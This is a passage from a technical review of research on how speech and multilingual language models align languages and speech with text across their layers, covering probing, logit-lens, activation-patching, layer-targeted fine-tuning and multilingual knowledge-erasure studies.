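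High scores on tasks that seem to require understanding don't settle this either. One such task is classifying spoken commands by what the speaker wants, such as a change of language. Frozen speech models reach over 99% accuracy on a common dataset of these commands, but Choi and colleagues got 100% on its standard test with a simple classifier that received only the number of times each word occurred. The term "semantic" adds to the confusion because speech researchers often use it for any representation derived from models such as HuBERT, according to *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives* (2026).

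Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, measured more directly how much of a representation each set of features accounts for. Their probe predicted the hidden states from known features of the audio and the words, rather than the reverse. They then left out one set of features at a time and measured how much more of the variation in the hidden states went unexplained.

The results can differ sharply from those of an ordinary probe. In the 12-layer wav2vec 2.0, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the phone with 70.3%, each at its best layer. Yet phone features explained more of the hidden states than the speaker's identity did. After fine-tuning for speech recognition, phone features explained more of the upper layers than before and raw sound features explained less.

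Word vectors and grammatical features each explained something the other didn't, and word vectors contributed more. Both contributed more in BERT than in wav2vec 2.0, which fits Choi's finding that pronunciation dominates in speech models. The comparison between kinds of features is approximate, because a larger or more detailed set can explain more simply by containing more numbers.

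## 2023 to 2026: alignment across languages and between speech and text

A recording of "The black dog sleeps" and the written sentence have the same content in very different forms, like a sentence and its French translation. If a model represents both forms alike, a developer can train it on labelled text, which is easier to collect than labelled speech, and then use it on speech. Chien and colleagues tried this in 2023 and reported the same "first align, then predict" pattern that Muller and colleagues had described in mBERT. However, developers designed the speech-text models to align speech with text, whereas nobody trained mBERT to align languages.

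### How the models combine speech and text

The study covers three models, SpeechLM-P, SpeechLM-H and SpeechUT, each with 12 Transformer layers. Speech passes through a convolutional encoder and then Layers 1 to 6, which process only speech. Text enters just before Layer 7, so Layers 7 to 12 process both speech and text.

SpeechLM and SpeechUT map speech and text to a common set of discrete units. In SpeechLM-P, these are phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. A pronunciation dictionary turns the written word "dog" into three phonemes, and a speech recogniser finds the phonemes in a recording. SpeechLM-H and SpeechUT instead use clusters of HuBERT features, and a separate model predicts which clusters a written sentence would produce if spoken.

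All three models were pre-trained on 960 hours of speech and 40 million sentences. They learned to predict the units of masked frames from speech and the written characters from text units. Training also replaced some of the speech vectors entering Layer 7 with the embeddings of their units, so the shared layers had to process sequences that mixed the two.

Much of the alignment between speech and text is therefore built in, and it mostly concerns pronunciation. The word "dog" enters the network as a sequence of sounds or sound-like units, which is much closer to a recording of "dog" than "dog" is to its French translation, "chien".

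### Training on text, testing on speech

Chien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on text alone by converting labelled sentences into units. For SpeechLM-P, they also repeated phonemes at random so that the sequences were about as long as real speech. They then tested the model on recordings. The table gives F1 scores for judging the sentiment of an utterance and finding named entities.

| Labelled training data | Sentiment: SpeechLM-P | SpeechLM-H | SpeechUT | Entities: SpeechLM-P | SpeechLM-H | SpeechUT |
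|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the speech, no text | 45.6 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 67.1 | 67.0 | 66.9 |
| Text only | 45.2 | 45.2 | 47.0 | 8.1 | 25.7 | 45.1 |
| Text and 1 hour of speech | 46.4 | 43.4 | 45.4 | 56.9 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
| Text and 3 hours of speech | – | – | – | 62.8 | 63.8 | 62.6 |

The speech totals 12.8 hours for sentiment and 14.5 hours for entities. The speech-only models wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, trained on all of it, scored 43.3 and 43.0 on sentiment and 63.4 and 61.9 on entities.

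For sentiment, labelled text was about as useful as labelled speech. The entity task is harder because the model has to spell out the names as well as label them, and only SpeechUT transferred reasonably well from text alone. Its score still relied on a separate language model that helps turn the output into plausible words. Without the language model, the three models scored 0.0, 1.2 and 9.7 on the development recordings. Adding ten minutes of labelled speech raised these scores to between 31.5 and 35.6.

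Such a large gain from ten minutes of speech suggests that speech and text were only roughly aligned after pre-training. Rough alignment may be enough to tell whether a remark is positive or negative, but not to spell out a name.

### Where speech and text become similar

Chien and colleagues located the alignment with average neuron-wise correlation, which compares each position in the hidden state separately. Their formula omits the absolute value, so negative correlations lower the score. On 500 recordings, the correlation between speech and text rose from Layer 6, peaked around Layers 9 and 10, and fell in the last layers. They suggest it falls because speech and text have different training losses.

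For SpeechLM-H and SpeechUT, however, the "text" in this comparison was a sequence of units computed from the recordings. The two sequences therefore lined up frame by frame, but the comparison left out any errors a model makes when predicting units from real text. Only the SpeechLM-P comparison used phonemes taken from a transcript.

Fine-tuning barely changed the correlations up to Layer 10, except in SpeechLM-H after training on entities in text. From Layer 11 upwards, the fine-tuned models diverged from the pre-trained ones. Chien and colleagues also found that two models fine-tuned on the same task, one with speech and one with text, had more similar hidden states than two models fine-tuned on different tasks with the same kind of input.

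They then froze different numbers of layers for the entity task. When some or all of the labelled speech was available, training only the top four layers worked almost as well as training all 12. With text alone, freezing some layers usually gave the best results, and freezing nine worked best for SpeechLM-H and SpeechUT. Text enters above Layer 6, so text examples can't change Layers 1 to 6, and the benefit must come from protecting Layers 7 to 9, where speech and text are becoming more similar. As with mBERT, though, a developer needs labels for the target input to find the best number of layers to freeze.

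These experiments test two parts of the 2021 claim, that similarity peaks below the top layer and that fine-tuning mostly preserves it. Chien and colleagues did not re-initialise any layers. Following Muller's team, they treat the upper layers as a predictor that works the same way for both inputs. As in the mBERT freezing experiments, the layers they trained may also have helped align the inputs.

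### Similar representations, different answers

Newer voice assistants often connect a speech encoder to a large language model. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave four such models the same questions in spoken and written form. On a set of reasoning questions, the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Omni answered 72.7% correctly from text and 59.9% from speech, even though CKA between its speech and text representations was high in the middle layers.

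To see where the answers separate, they measured how strongly each layer favours the correct answer, using the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. They averaged this margin over Layers 23 to 28 and subtracted the speech margin from the text margin. The difference was +0.135 for the 233 questions the model got right only from text, and −0.230 for the 107 it got right only from speech. Because they grouped the questions by outcome, these differences show where the two inputs diverge but don't explain why.

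This is a problem for the second half of "align, then predict", because the upper layers here process two well-aligned inputs differently. Other speech models may fail earlier, at the alignment step. Qwen2-Audio, for instance, had no clear band of high similarity in its middle layers.

Better alignment tends to go with better results from speech. In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained eight speech models and compared their checkpoints. The cosine similarity between speech and text accounted for 75% of the variation in the performance gap when training changed the language model only through small added matrices, and 39% when it changed all the weights.

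In some models, the middle layers encode speech as written words. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) recovered the written form of spoken words from the hidden states of models that were trained to predict the next token in mixed sequences of speech and text, but not to transcribe speech. Recovery was best in the middle layers and declined towards the output.

### Spoken translations

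OpenAI's Whisper has an encoder that processes speech and a decoder that writes text. It was trained to transcribe speech in many languages and translate it into English. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Speech Translation*, froze the encoder and trained the decoder on 428 hours of English speech with Chinese translations. This also improved translation into Chinese from languages absent from that data. BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 15.7 to 23.0 for French speech, from 16.8 to 24.0 for German and from 15.9 to 19.2 for Japanese. The frozen encoder evidently represented the four languages similarly enough for the decoder to apply what it had learned from English.

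Spoken translations can also resemble each other just because they share names and loanwords. Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2025), in *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically*, removed sentences with such words and paired distant languages, such as English with Chinese and German with Japanese. Using the final layers of Whisper's 32-layer encoder, they could still match recordings with their translations far more often than chance. They also compared two smaller models of the same design, one trained without translation. They matched recordings less often with that model, especially when using its final layer. Training on translations therefore probably contributes a lot to Whisper's alignment.

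*Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar role for translation training. For each vector that a speech component passes to a language model, it finds the closest word in the model's vocabulary. These tended to be English words that matched the speaker's meaning in models built on Whisper, but English words that sounded like the speech in Phi-4-Multimodal.

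Models differ in how well they align languages with each other and speech with text. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?*, compared representations of 30 languages in three models and found that they were generally less similar across languages for speech than for text. In the two models not explicitly trained to align speech and text, the representation of a written sentence was usually less similar to that of its own recording than to that of its closest written translation.

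### Mapping speech to sentence meaning

Self-supervised speech models are a better test of whether alignment can arise without being trained for, because their pre-training uses neither transcripts nor translations. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (Krahn and Fosler-Lussier, 2026) studies nine of them in 76 languages. Eight are multilingual, and the ninth, WavLM Base+, is an English model used as a baseline.

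Their probe links speech to SONAR, a text encoder trained to give translations of a sentence similar vectors. For a recording of "Le chien noir dort", the test works as follows:

1. Run the recording through the frozen speech model and average the hidden states of all frames at one layer.
2. Apply a linear map to get a vector in SONAR's space.
3. Compare this vector with SONAR's vectors for all the English test sentences.
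4. Count the result as correct if the closest one belongs to "The black dog sleeps".

The map itself is

z = W · norm(h̄) + b

where h̄ is the average hidden state, and training sets W and b. For a model with 1,024 numbers per hidden state, that makes about a million trainable weights. Training pulls z towards the vector of the correct English sentence and away from the others. The main dataset, FLEURS, has 350 test sentences, so guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time. Its test speakers don't appear in the training recordings.

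A map trained only on French can show that French hidden states contain information about meaning, but not that the model represents French like other languages, because the map may have learned its own associations between French sounds and English sentences. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier therefore trained three kinds of map: a separate one for each language, a shared one for all the languages, and a shared one trained without the language being tested. The last kind works for French only if what it learned from the other languages also applies to French.

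### Languages left out of probe training

The best result for a shared map came from w2v-BERT 2.0, a 24-layer model that combines wav2vec 2.0's task with the prediction of masked units. Its accuracy, averaged over the 39 languages other than English, was 47% with one shared map and 36% with separate maps. OmniASR-7B, the largest of a family of wav2vec 2.0 models trained on more than 1,600 languages, reached 33% with a shared map on left-out languages, compared with 30% with separate maps. XEUS, a 19-layer model trained on 4,057 languages, fell from 33% with separate maps to 15% with a shared one. So even when meaning can be read from a model within each language, the languages may not share a representation of it.

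The shared maps had a large advantage in training data. FLEURS has about 2,600 training recordings per language, so a map that leaves out one language still learns from about 100,000. A fairer test of sharing compares the shared map that includes the language with the one that leaves it out, since both have nearly the same amount of data. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier report all three kinds of score for sentences that contain names:

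| Model | Separate maps | Shared map | Language left out | Left out, names masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w2v-BERT 2.0 | 42 | 55 | 40 | 33 |
| OmniASR-7B | 36 | 44 | 41 | 31 |
| XEUS | 41 | 36 | 21 | 12 |
| WavLM Base+ (English only) | 18 | 17 | 13 | 6 |

OmniASR-7B loses only 3 points when the test language is left out, while w2v-BERT 2.0 and XEUS lose 15 points each. OmniASR-7B therefore gives the clearest evidence that the same directions in the hidden state represent meaning in many languages. The 3-point loss is an average, however, and there are exceptions. In a check on six languages (English, German, Hindi, Mandarin, Swahili and Yoruba), OmniASR-7B's accuracy was 39% with separate maps and 27% when the test language was left out.

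The last column tests whether the maps simply match names that sound alike across languages. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier replaced the names in the English sentences with phrases such as "the place". Accuracy fell, but the two best models stayed well above the English-only baseline, so names explain only part of their results. XEUS's score fell by almost half, bringing it closer to that baseline.

### One voice per language

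The second dataset contains New Testament recordings in 48 languages, with one speaker per language. With separate maps, XEUS reached 60% on these recordings, compared with 33% on FLEURS, even though there were about four times as many sentences to choose from. WavLM Base+ averaged 48%, though it was pre-trained only on English.

An English-only model is unlikely to have learned what sentences in dozens of other languages mean. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier suggest that the map can more easily learn to link particular sounds with particular content when all the recordings share a voice and recording conditions. On verses with names, OmniASR-7B scored 64% with separate maps, 28% with a shared map and 16% on left-out languages, so most of what the separate maps learned did not transfer across languages.

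The comparison isn't perfect, because the datasets also differ in their texts and languages, and FLEURS doesn't identify its speakers. But religious recordings are among the few sources of speech for many small languages, so a high score on them could easily be mistaken for evidence that a model represents meaning well in those languages.

### How far "align, then predict" fits speech models

Across the OmniASR family, the number of Transformer layers grows from 24 to 128, but the layer where meaning is easiest to read moves only from Layer 14 to Layer 28. Accuracy declines after that layer, as in the English wav2vec 2.0, because the upper layers predict sound. In w2v-BERT 2.0 and XEUS, meaning stays readable in higher layers.

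From the smallest OmniASR model to the largest, accuracy with separate maps rose from 14% to 68% for the languages with the most speech data, but only from 6% to 12% for those with the least.

Fine-tuning for speech recognition moves the peak to deeper layers and makes meaning much easier to read. With separate maps, OmniASR-7B rose from 30% to 76% or 82%, depending on the kind of decoder used for recognition. On left-out languages, the better of these two versions rose from 33% to 57%. Transfer improved, but a 25-point gap opened between left-out languages and languages with their own map.

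Krahn and Fosler-Lussier describe the added information as language-specific. Subtracting each language's average vector recovered most of the lost transfer, so much of this information is a constant shift, as in mBERT. In the smallest OmniASR model, though, one version of the fine-tuning made transfer worse. On sentences with names, accuracy rose from 12% to 38% with separate maps but fell from 12% to 8% on left-out languages.

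The first half of "align, then predict" therefore describes some self-supervised speech models reasonably well. OmniASR-7B is the best example and XEUS is a poor one. The alignment is also harder to use than in mBERT, where shifting the vectors was enough to match most sentences with their translations. These speech models need a linear map trained on English text to pick out the directions that represent meaning. In *SAMU-XLSR*, Khurana, Laurent and Glass (2022) retrained XLS-R, another multilingual speech model, to match the vectors of a text encoder, because XLS-R alone didn't place spoken translations close together.

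The second half of the "first align, then predict" pattern remains largely untested for these models. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier kept every layer frozen, so their results can't show whether a task trained in one language would rely on the shared directions, or whether new upper layers could replace the pre-trained ones. Repeating the 2021 re-initialisation experiment with speech models could test the second question.

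## 2024 to 2026: where generative models share meaning across languages

A tagger built on mBERT outputs "noun" for both "dog" and "chien", so its upper layers can treat English and French alike. But a text generator asked in French which animal barks has to write "chien", so it must select French at some layer. If languages share a representation inside the model, the upper layers have to convert that representation into the words of one language.

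Many researchers divide generative models into three parts. The lower layers take in the words of a particular language and map them to a representation that languages share, the middle layers work with that representation, and the upper layers turn the result into words. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, call the three parts input space, concept space and output space.

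The 2021 account divides mBERT into two parts because Muller and colleagues fine-tuned the model to output labels. In pre-training, mBERT had to predict words in a particular language, so it may already have had a third part for this. Tagging and parsing don't require that part, which may help explain why mBERT's top layers were so easy to replace.

### Reading words from the middle layers

Wendler and colleagues asked whether a model trained mostly on English works internally in English, even when neither the question nor the answer is in English. They studied Llama 2, Meta's family of text generators, in versions with 32, 40 and 80 layers. About 90% of its training text is English and 0.13% is Chinese, which is still 2.6 billion tokens.

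One of their prompts lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" (flower) and an opening quotation mark. The next token should be 花, the Chinese word for flower. Normally, only the last layer's hidden state goes through the output layer to produce a prediction. The logit lens applies the output layer earlier:

1. Take the hidden state of the prompt's last token at some layer, such as Layer 20.
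2. Multiply it by the output layer's matrix, which gives one score for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax.
4. Read off the probabilities of 花 and "flower".

This needs no extra training, because hidden states have the same length at every layer. A related method, the tuned lens, trains a map from each layer to the model's final prediction. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because such a map would learn to turn an intermediate "flower" into the final 花, hiding the effect they were looking for.

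They used 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. In all three model sizes, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word rose sharply and then declined. The Chinese word grew slowly and shot up only in the last five layers. A task that asked for the missing word in a Chinese sentence gave the same pattern. These were the stages in the 80-layer model when it translated into Chinese:

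| Layers | Dominant language | Entropy of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | None | About 14 bits |
| 41–70 | English | 1–2 bits |
| 71–80 | Chinese | Low |

An entropy of 14 bits is the uncertainty of choosing among about 16,000 equally likely tokens, and 1 to 2 bits is that of choosing among two to four. So the lens shows almost nothing in the first half of the model, then a fairly definite English word, then the Chinese one.

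The English stage was weaker when the model only had to repeat a word, and Chinese rose together with English. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the vocabulary plays a part, because the English stage seemed less pronounced where a language had its own tokens. All their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian.

### Why an English word need not mean an English thought

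It is tempting to conclude that Llama 2 translates "fleur" into English and then into Chinese. An invented example shows how the lens could produce "flower" without this happening. Suppose hidden states have three numbers. The first separates flowers from mountains, the second separates Chinese from English, and the third stores anything else, such as the instruction to answer in Chinese. The output layer has these vectors:

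| Word | Vector | Score for (2, 0, 5) | Score for (2, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| flower | (2, −1, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| 花 | (1, 2, 0) | 2 | 6 |
| mountain | (−2, −1, 0) | −4 | −6 |
| 山 (mountain) | (−1, 2, 0) | −2 | 2 |

Let (2, 0, 5) be the hidden state at a middle layer. Its second number is zero, so it isn't marked as either English or Chinese. Yet the softmax gives "flower" a probability of 88% and 花 only 12%, because the vectors for English words have larger first numbers. The third number in the hidden state is the largest, but it doesn't affect the scores because every word's vector has a zero there. At the last layer, the state (2, 2, 0) gives 花 a probability of 96%.

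Wendler and colleagues propose that something similar happens in Llama 2, with English words lying closer to the shared concepts than their Chinese equivalents do because English dominates the training data. To check how much of the hidden state the lens can use, they measured how closely the hidden state lines up with the vocabulary's vectors, relative to how closely those vectors line up with one another. In the 80-layer model, this value stayed around 20% until Layer 70, then rose to about 30% just as the prediction switched to Chinese. Most of what the middle layers contain therefore lies in directions that barely affect the lens's output.

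They conclude that the model's internal common language consists of concepts that lean towards English. On this reading, English is a pivot in meaning, but the model doesn't literally translate into it. The low alignment with the vocabulary supports this reading but doesn't prove it, because the remaining directions could hold a language-neutral concept or details of the prompt unrelated to the question.

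Others describe the same kind of evidence in stronger terms. Wendler and colleagues quote a 2023 news article according to which a model "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". *LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) cites both the Llama 2 study and Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) as confirming that such models reason in English-based representations, although the Llama 2 study did not go that far. It also cites Anthropic's 2025 work on circuits, the chains of internal features that lead to an output, for the finding that multilingual models often use English as their default. According to *LinguaMap*, Zhao and colleagues, who looked for language-specific neurons in 2024, arrived at the same three spaces as Wendler's team.

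*LinguaMap* contains evidence that the lean towards English depends on the model. Tamo and colleagues applied the logit lens at every position of a generated answer and classified the resulting words with a language identifier. In Qwen-3-32B, English dominated until about Layer 55 of 64, even when the whole prompt was in another language. In Bloom-7.1B, the probability of English stayed below 0.1 when the prompt was in another language. The prompt's language was clearest near the input and output, and the middle layers were an unclear mixture. A multilingual generator evidently doesn't need to pass through English words, but Bloom answers questions so poorly that its middle layers may not be a good example of multilingual reasoning.

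### Exchanging hidden states between prompts

The logit lens is a way to observe a model without changing it. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) intervened using activation patching. They copied a hidden state from one run of the model into another and checked how the output changed, working mainly with the 32-layer Llama 2.

In one run, the model translated "book" from German to Italian. In the other, it translated "lemon" from French to Chinese. Dumas and colleagues replaced the hidden state of the last token in the lemon prompt with the one from the book prompt, at a single layer, and let the model continue. The most likely output depended on the layer:

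| Layer of the replacement | Output |
|---|---|
| 1–12 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 13 to about 17 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| About 17 to 32 | "Book" in Italian |

Replacing the state in the lowest 12 layers has no lasting effect, because later layers can rebuild the missing information from the rest of the lemon prompt. From Layer 13, the copied state carries the instruction to write Italian but not yet the concept "book", so later layers still use attention to get the concept from the French word for lemon. From about Layer 17, the copied state contains the concept too. The model thus determines the output language before the concept, and for a few layers the two can vary separately.

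This order may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues point to parallel work on factual recall by Fierro and colleagues, which also found that language and content enter at different layers, but in the opposite order. The examples in a translation prompt fix the output language before the model reaches the last word, which may be why language enters first in translation.

The swap does not show whether the model represents a concept the same way in every language. The model might represent the German "Buch" and the French "livre" differently and have a separate method for each pair of languages. To test this, Dumas and colleagues replaced the state of the word awaiting translation, instead of the state at the end of the prompt, at one layer and all the layers above it. When they started at any layer from 1 to 16, the model produced the Chinese word for "book" instead of the one for "lemon".

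They then repeated this with an average. They ran five prompts that contained the word for "book" in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, each asking for a translation into a different language, and averaged the five hidden states of that word. If each state is the sum of a concept and a language part, the average is

average state = concept + average of the five language parts

and the concept survives intact. If concept and language are inseparable, the average should be a confusing mixture. In fact, the model gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability than with the state from a single language. Averaging over different example words while keeping the languages fixed brought no such gain. The result held in other models, including Llama 2 70B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, a model whose developers trained it specifically to be multilingual.

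Part of the gain could have a simpler cause, because one of the five words was Chinese and the answer had to be Chinese too. Another of their experiments avoids this problem by averaging states from source prompts that contained no English and putting them into a prompt for an English definition. By an automatic measure of similarity, the resulting definitions were about as close to reference definitions as those the model wrote for the plain English word, or slightly closer.

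Together, these results are good evidence that Llama 2 uses a shared representation for simple, concrete words rather than a separate one for each language. They don't settle the dispute about whether that representation is neutral or English, because if the model turned all five words into an internal equivalent of the English "book", averaging would preserve that just as well. Dumas and colleagues also didn't test words without close equivalents, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

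Copying a whole hidden state can also carry over unwanted information about language. In *Exploring Cross-lingual Latent Transplantation*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2024) copied activations from English prompts into the same prompts in other languages, trying every combination of source and target layer in a chat version of Llama 2. On a question-answering task, copying a layer's complete output lowered the share of answers in the right language from 83% to 72% on average, while copying only the feed-forward part raised it to 89%. Many of the combinations join layers at very different depths, so the averages mostly show that copying a layer's complete output between languages is risky, and they don't show which layers are shared.

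Dumas and colleagues report that a 2024 logit-lens study by Wu and colleagues found English words in the middle layers whatever the language or type of input, which extends the pattern beyond written language. The result resembles the finding that intermediate layers of speech models can encode spoken words as text. But it has the same weakness as the Llama 2 results, because the lens can only express a hidden state in the words of the vocabulary.

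### Where translations look alike

The three-part account predicts that the hidden states of translations become similar in the lower layers, stay similar in the middle and separate again near the output. Tamo and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions in English and five other languages. They averaged the hidden states over each prompt and calculated the cosine similarity between the averages for the English version and its translation.

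In Qwen-3-32B, similarity rose quickly, stayed high from Layer 6 to Layer 55, and then fell slightly. In those middle layers, it was close to 0.99 for Spanish and French, 0.95 to 0.97 for Arabic and Japanese, and just under 0.9 for Hindi. Similarity fell much more in the late layers of the 30-layer Bloom. It was 0.97 to 0.99 in the middle layers but dropped in Layers 24 to 30 to as little as 0.36 for Arabic and 0.42 for Hindi.

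The high similarity values in the middle layers are weaker evidence than they look, because Tamo and colleagues compared only matching prompts. Every prompt also contained the same long instructions, translated into its language, so two prompts with different questions might have been almost as similar. Del and Fishel found a comparable problem with the start token in mBERT's lower layers.

Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, included the missing comparison for English and Mandarin. They sorted the hidden states of individual tokens into clusters, separately at each layer, and calculated what share of each sentence fell into each cluster. The overlap between two sentences is

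overlap = Σ min(English share, Mandarin share)

summed over all clusters. If an English sentence has shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in three clusters and its translation has 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the overlap is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7. Specht and colleagues measured this for 5,000 translated pairs, then shuffled the Mandarin sentences and measured it again. The table gives averages over all layers and the layer where the two values differ most.

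| Model | Translations | Shuffled pairs | Layer with the largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 6 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.176 | 0.152 | 3 of 32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 9 of 36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 11 of 64 |

In Qwen3-8B, more than 80% of the overlap between translations remains when the translations are replaced with unrelated sentences. The rest depends on shared content and is almost zero in GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English. Sharing across languages therefore seems to come from multilingual training, not simply from training a large Transformer on text.

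The difference peaks in the lower third of the multilingual models, well before the centre of the broad plateau in *LinguaMap*. The two measures are too different to compare directly, since clusters of single tokens may pick up matching words, while averages over whole prompts may reflect their general subject. The clusters also covered fewer tokens with depth, falling from around 65% in the early layers to 40% in the later ones, which may make shared content harder to detect in later layers. So there is reasonable evidence that representations of different languages become similar in early layers, but less agreement about where they are most alike.

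### Training only the last layers

Tamo and colleagues used the three-part account to fix a model's tendency to answer in the wrong language. When the instructions were in English and the question in another language, Qwen-3-32B answered 60.5% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge. The instructions asked for answers in the language of the question, but only 8.4% were in that language. If the upper layers determine the output language, training only those layers should correct this without disturbing the model's knowledge.

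They trained the models on questions about business subjects in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, with reasoning and answers in the same language. They kept a fifth of the 2,500 examples for validation. They updated the last two of Qwen's 64 layers and the last of Bloom's 30, and froze everything else. For comparison, they also trained all the layers or a random selection of them.

These are Qwen's results with English instructions and questions in other languages. Each cell gives the percentage of answers in the right language, then the score on the task. MGSM consists of maths problems, and XQuAD consists of questions whose answers are in a given passage.

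| Layers trained | MMLU, other subjects | MGSM | XQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 / 60.5 | 6.8 / 57.0 | 11.0 / 52.7 |
| All | 99.9 / 78.8 | 95.0 / 87.0 | 100.0 / 51.9 |
| Last two | 99.6 / 74.4 | 98.6 / 84.6 | 100.0 / 53.5 |
| Random selection | 98.3 / 1.7 | 53.8 / 0.0 | 97.9 / 1.1 |

Training two layers thus controlled the output language about as well as training all 64, and lowered task scores by at most a few points. On MMLU, Bloom answered in the right language 98.7% of the time after training, up from 29.5%. Its accuracy was 22.3% before training and 21.1% afterwards. Guessing among four options gets about 25%, so these scores are little evidence of whether the training preserved Bloom's knowledge.

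Better transfer between languages explains only part of the rise in Qwen's task scores. Its score on English maths problems rose from 66.0% to 95.6%, even though it had always answered those in English. The examples probably also taught it how to lay out its reasoning and answer.

Tamo and colleagues take the failure of the random selection as evidence that the choice of layers matters. But training all the layers worked, and that includes the ones in the random selection. Their tests with different numbers of final layers suggest that training itself was unstable. After one pass through the data, training anything from one to five of Qwen's last layers gave at least 99.5% of answers in the right language. After five passes, the results were erratic:

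| Last layers trained | Right language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1 | 73.7 |
| 2 | 99.4 | 76.8 |
| 3 | 87.3 | 40.7 |
| 4 | 45.4 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |

A fairer comparison would train two neighbouring layers near the input or in the middle, with settings that suit them. Tamo and colleagues also report that similarity in the middle layers stayed the same after training, which they count as evidence that the change was confined to the top. But the middle layers were frozen and lie below the trained ones, so their output for the same prompts could not have changed.

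The experiment shows that changing the last two layers is enough to switch the output language. Training only the top of mBERT worked less well for Wu and Dredze's entity recogniser, but they were teaching the model a new task, which required changes to lower layers. Qwen could already answer the questions and only had to express its answers in another language.

The languages of the training examples also matter for generators. English-only training, which works for mBERT's labelling tasks, may teach a generator's upper layers to answer in English. Tamo and colleagues didn't test this case, but they did train without English. After they trained Bloom's last layer, the share of English MMLU questions it answered in English fell from 99% to 87.5%. On the other two tests, the share reached 100%. Top-only training can therefore affect a language missing from the examples, but it doesn't always.

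### Erasing knowledge through one layer

Shared middle layers should also make it possible to change what a model knows in several languages at once. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) tested this by trying to remove knowledge of chemistry from Llama-3.1-8B. Developers might want to remove dangerous knowledge this way, and if the removal worked in only one language, a user could get around it by asking in another.

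They first trained the model on school chemistry, history and law questions in seven languages, so that it could answer them reliably. Then they changed the weights of a single layer, using questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Their main method pushes the layer's hidden states for chemistry questions towards a fixed random vector and keeps those for history and law close to their old values. Finally, they tested the model in the same three languages and in German, French, Hindi and Italian.

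To choose the layer, they looked for high CKA between languages and for hidden states that don't group by language. This pointed to Layers 8 to 23 of 32. The table shows average accuracy in the three languages used for the edit and in the four others. A successful edit lowers the chemistry scores and leaves the history and law scores unchanged.

| Edited layer | Chemistry, edited languages | Chemistry, others | History and law, edited languages | History and law, others |
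|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 72.5 | 69.3 | 51.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 47.3 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 61.7 | 31.8 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 65.3 | 46.8 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.3 | 49.8 |
| 30 | 77.3 | 71.5 | 69.3 | 51.5 |

An edit at any of the layers from 2 to 16 removed knowledge of chemistry in all seven languages. Knowledge of history and law was protected in English, Spanish and Portuguese, but only edits at the middle layers also preserved it in the other four languages. At Layer 2, the protection did little for German or Italian, presumably because the layer still processes these languages differently. At Layer 16, it carried over almost completely. Like the edit at Layer 2, re-initialising mBERT's first two layers affected languages unevenly.

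At Layer 30, the edit changed almost nothing. Li and colleagues explain that earlier layers have already retrieved the knowledge by then, so the upper layers only put it into words. The edit may also have been too weak at that depth, since even the scores in the edited languages hardly moved. However, Li and colleagues report that the edit still failed when they varied the learning rate, the number of steps and the strength of the protection.

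Their other experiments make it doubtful that similarity between languages is a reliable guide to the best layer. In the 28-layer Qwen-2.5-7B, the same criteria picked out Layers 19 to 24. These are average scores over 12 languages:

| Edited layer | Chemistry | History and law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 14.8 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| 19 | 15.8 | 13.3 |
| 23 | 33.7 | 14.0 |

Layer 12 lies outside the chosen region, but editing it erased far more chemistry than editing Layer 19 and lowered history and law by less than 2 extra points. Editing Layer 23, which lies inside the region, largely failed. The result also depends on the method. With SimNPO, which directly trains the model against giving the old answers, editing Layer 3 of Llama reduced chemistry to 0.6% and left history and law at 60.4%. At the recommended Layer 9, the figures were 0.0% and 58.6%. Editing low layers therefore does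 not always cause severe damage.

Before the extra training, Llama scored only 3 to 12% on the chemistry questions, so the edit mostly removed answers it had just learned in all seven languages. Knowledge from pre-training, which a model may have learned mainly in English, could behave differently.

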